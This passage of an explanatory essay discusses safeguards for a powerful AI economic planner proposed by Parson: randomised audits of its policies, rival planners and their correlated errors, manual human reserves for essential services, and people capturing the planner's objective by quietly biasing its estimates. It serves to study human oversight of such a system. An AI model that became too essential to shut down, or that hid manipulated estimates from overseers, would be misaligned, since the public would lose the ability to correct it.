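An auditor could test a planner's policies without following its reasoning, just as doctors can test a drug without knowing how it works. Suppose the planner proposes a tax on fertiliser to clean up rivers. The auditor could choose 200 farming districts, apply the tax in 100 of them at random, and compare river quality and farm incomes in the two groups after two years. Tests like this would catch many ordinary errors. They wouldn't work for a decision that affects the whole world at once, such as how fast to use up a mineral, or for harm that takes 50 years to appear. Someone would also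 need the power to cancel the tax if the results were bad, which would bring back some direct human control.

### Rival planners and human reserves

Having two planners would let people compare their results and would limit the damage from either one's mistakes. Parson's design makes this difficult because he says a planner must have exclusive authority over the transactions it covers. Suppose one planner adds $20 a tonne to the price of fertiliser and its rival adds nothing. Farms will buy from the rival's factories, and the first planner's tax will do little to reduce river pollution. The first planner could charge the same $20 on fertiliser from outside its area, as some countries do with carbon taxes on imports. Each planner would then control a separate territory, and most people could change planners only by moving to the other one's territory.

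The second planner could instead have no power and only publish its own proposals, and people would look closely wherever the two disagreed. If each planner is wrong once in 100 decisions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same decision once in 10,000. If half their errors come from something they share, such as the same training data, this rises to about once in 200. A second planner therefore helps only to the extent that it differs from the first, and companies that train planners on the same data with the same methods may not produce very different ones.

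Parson also considers a narrower planner, Capital Max, which would invest in competition with private capital markets. An inventor whom Capital Max turned down could still go to a private investor, which answers much of the objection about the Walkman. But if Capital Max were as good as its supporters hope, it would win most of the business, and the private investors who were supposed to keep it in check would disappear.

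People could also keep the ability to run electricity, water, food distribution and payments without the planner. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, because they still knew how and the equipment still allowed it. Keeping this ability protects against a breakdown, and against the planner becoming so necessary that nobody dares to switch it off.

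The skills need regular practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. An economy would need thousands of people to practise work that the planner did better, and they would look like a waste of money in every year without an emergency. Experts who record what they know to train and correct machines also create the data used to replace them, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. Keeping essential services running would fall short of running an economy, but it might give people a few months to repair the planner or build something else.

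### Who would control the objective

Each of these safeguards assumes that the planner is honestly pursuing the objective the public chose. Parson thinks the biggest risk with the objective is that somebody captures it. Max is supposed to end the struggle for favours and monopolies in separate markets, but control of its objective would be a bigger prize than any of those. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a group that diverted one dollar in every 10,000 would gain over $10 billion a year, and a loss that small would be almost impossible for anyone else to notice.

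Such a group could change the planner's decisions without winning a vote. If voters have decided that clean air counts triple, the planner shouldn't build the factory that adds 10 units of consumption and removes 4 units of clean air, because 10 − 12 is −2. But if an engineer lowers the pollution estimate from 4 units to 3, the result becomes 10 − 9, or 1, and the planner builds the factory although the voters' decision hasn't changed. A planner would need millions of estimates like this one, and Parson warns that many people would want quiet influence over the technical steps between the parameters and the prices.

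They would also find it easier to hide. Journalists can find a tax exemption that a minister gives a company and ask her about it, but a lower price set by a planner looks like the outcome of a neutral calculation. Lobbyists could still try to persuade the engineers, the people who chose the data, and whoever approved the next version of the software, even though the minister's override was removed partly to leave them nobody to persuade. The public would have given up direct control, and a few people might have acquired it without any announcement.

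Parson has no complete solution. He recommends vigilance, as much openness as possible while people design and train the planner, and a way for those it harms to seek redress. A government could also have separate teams make the most valuable estimates and publish their disagreements, but it couldn't do this for millions of estimates.

If the builders made the planner impossible to override so that no politician could corrupt it, they would also protect anything that somebody had secretly put into it beforehand. Even if a journalist later proved that the engineer had taken a bribe, nobody could override the planner to close the factory.
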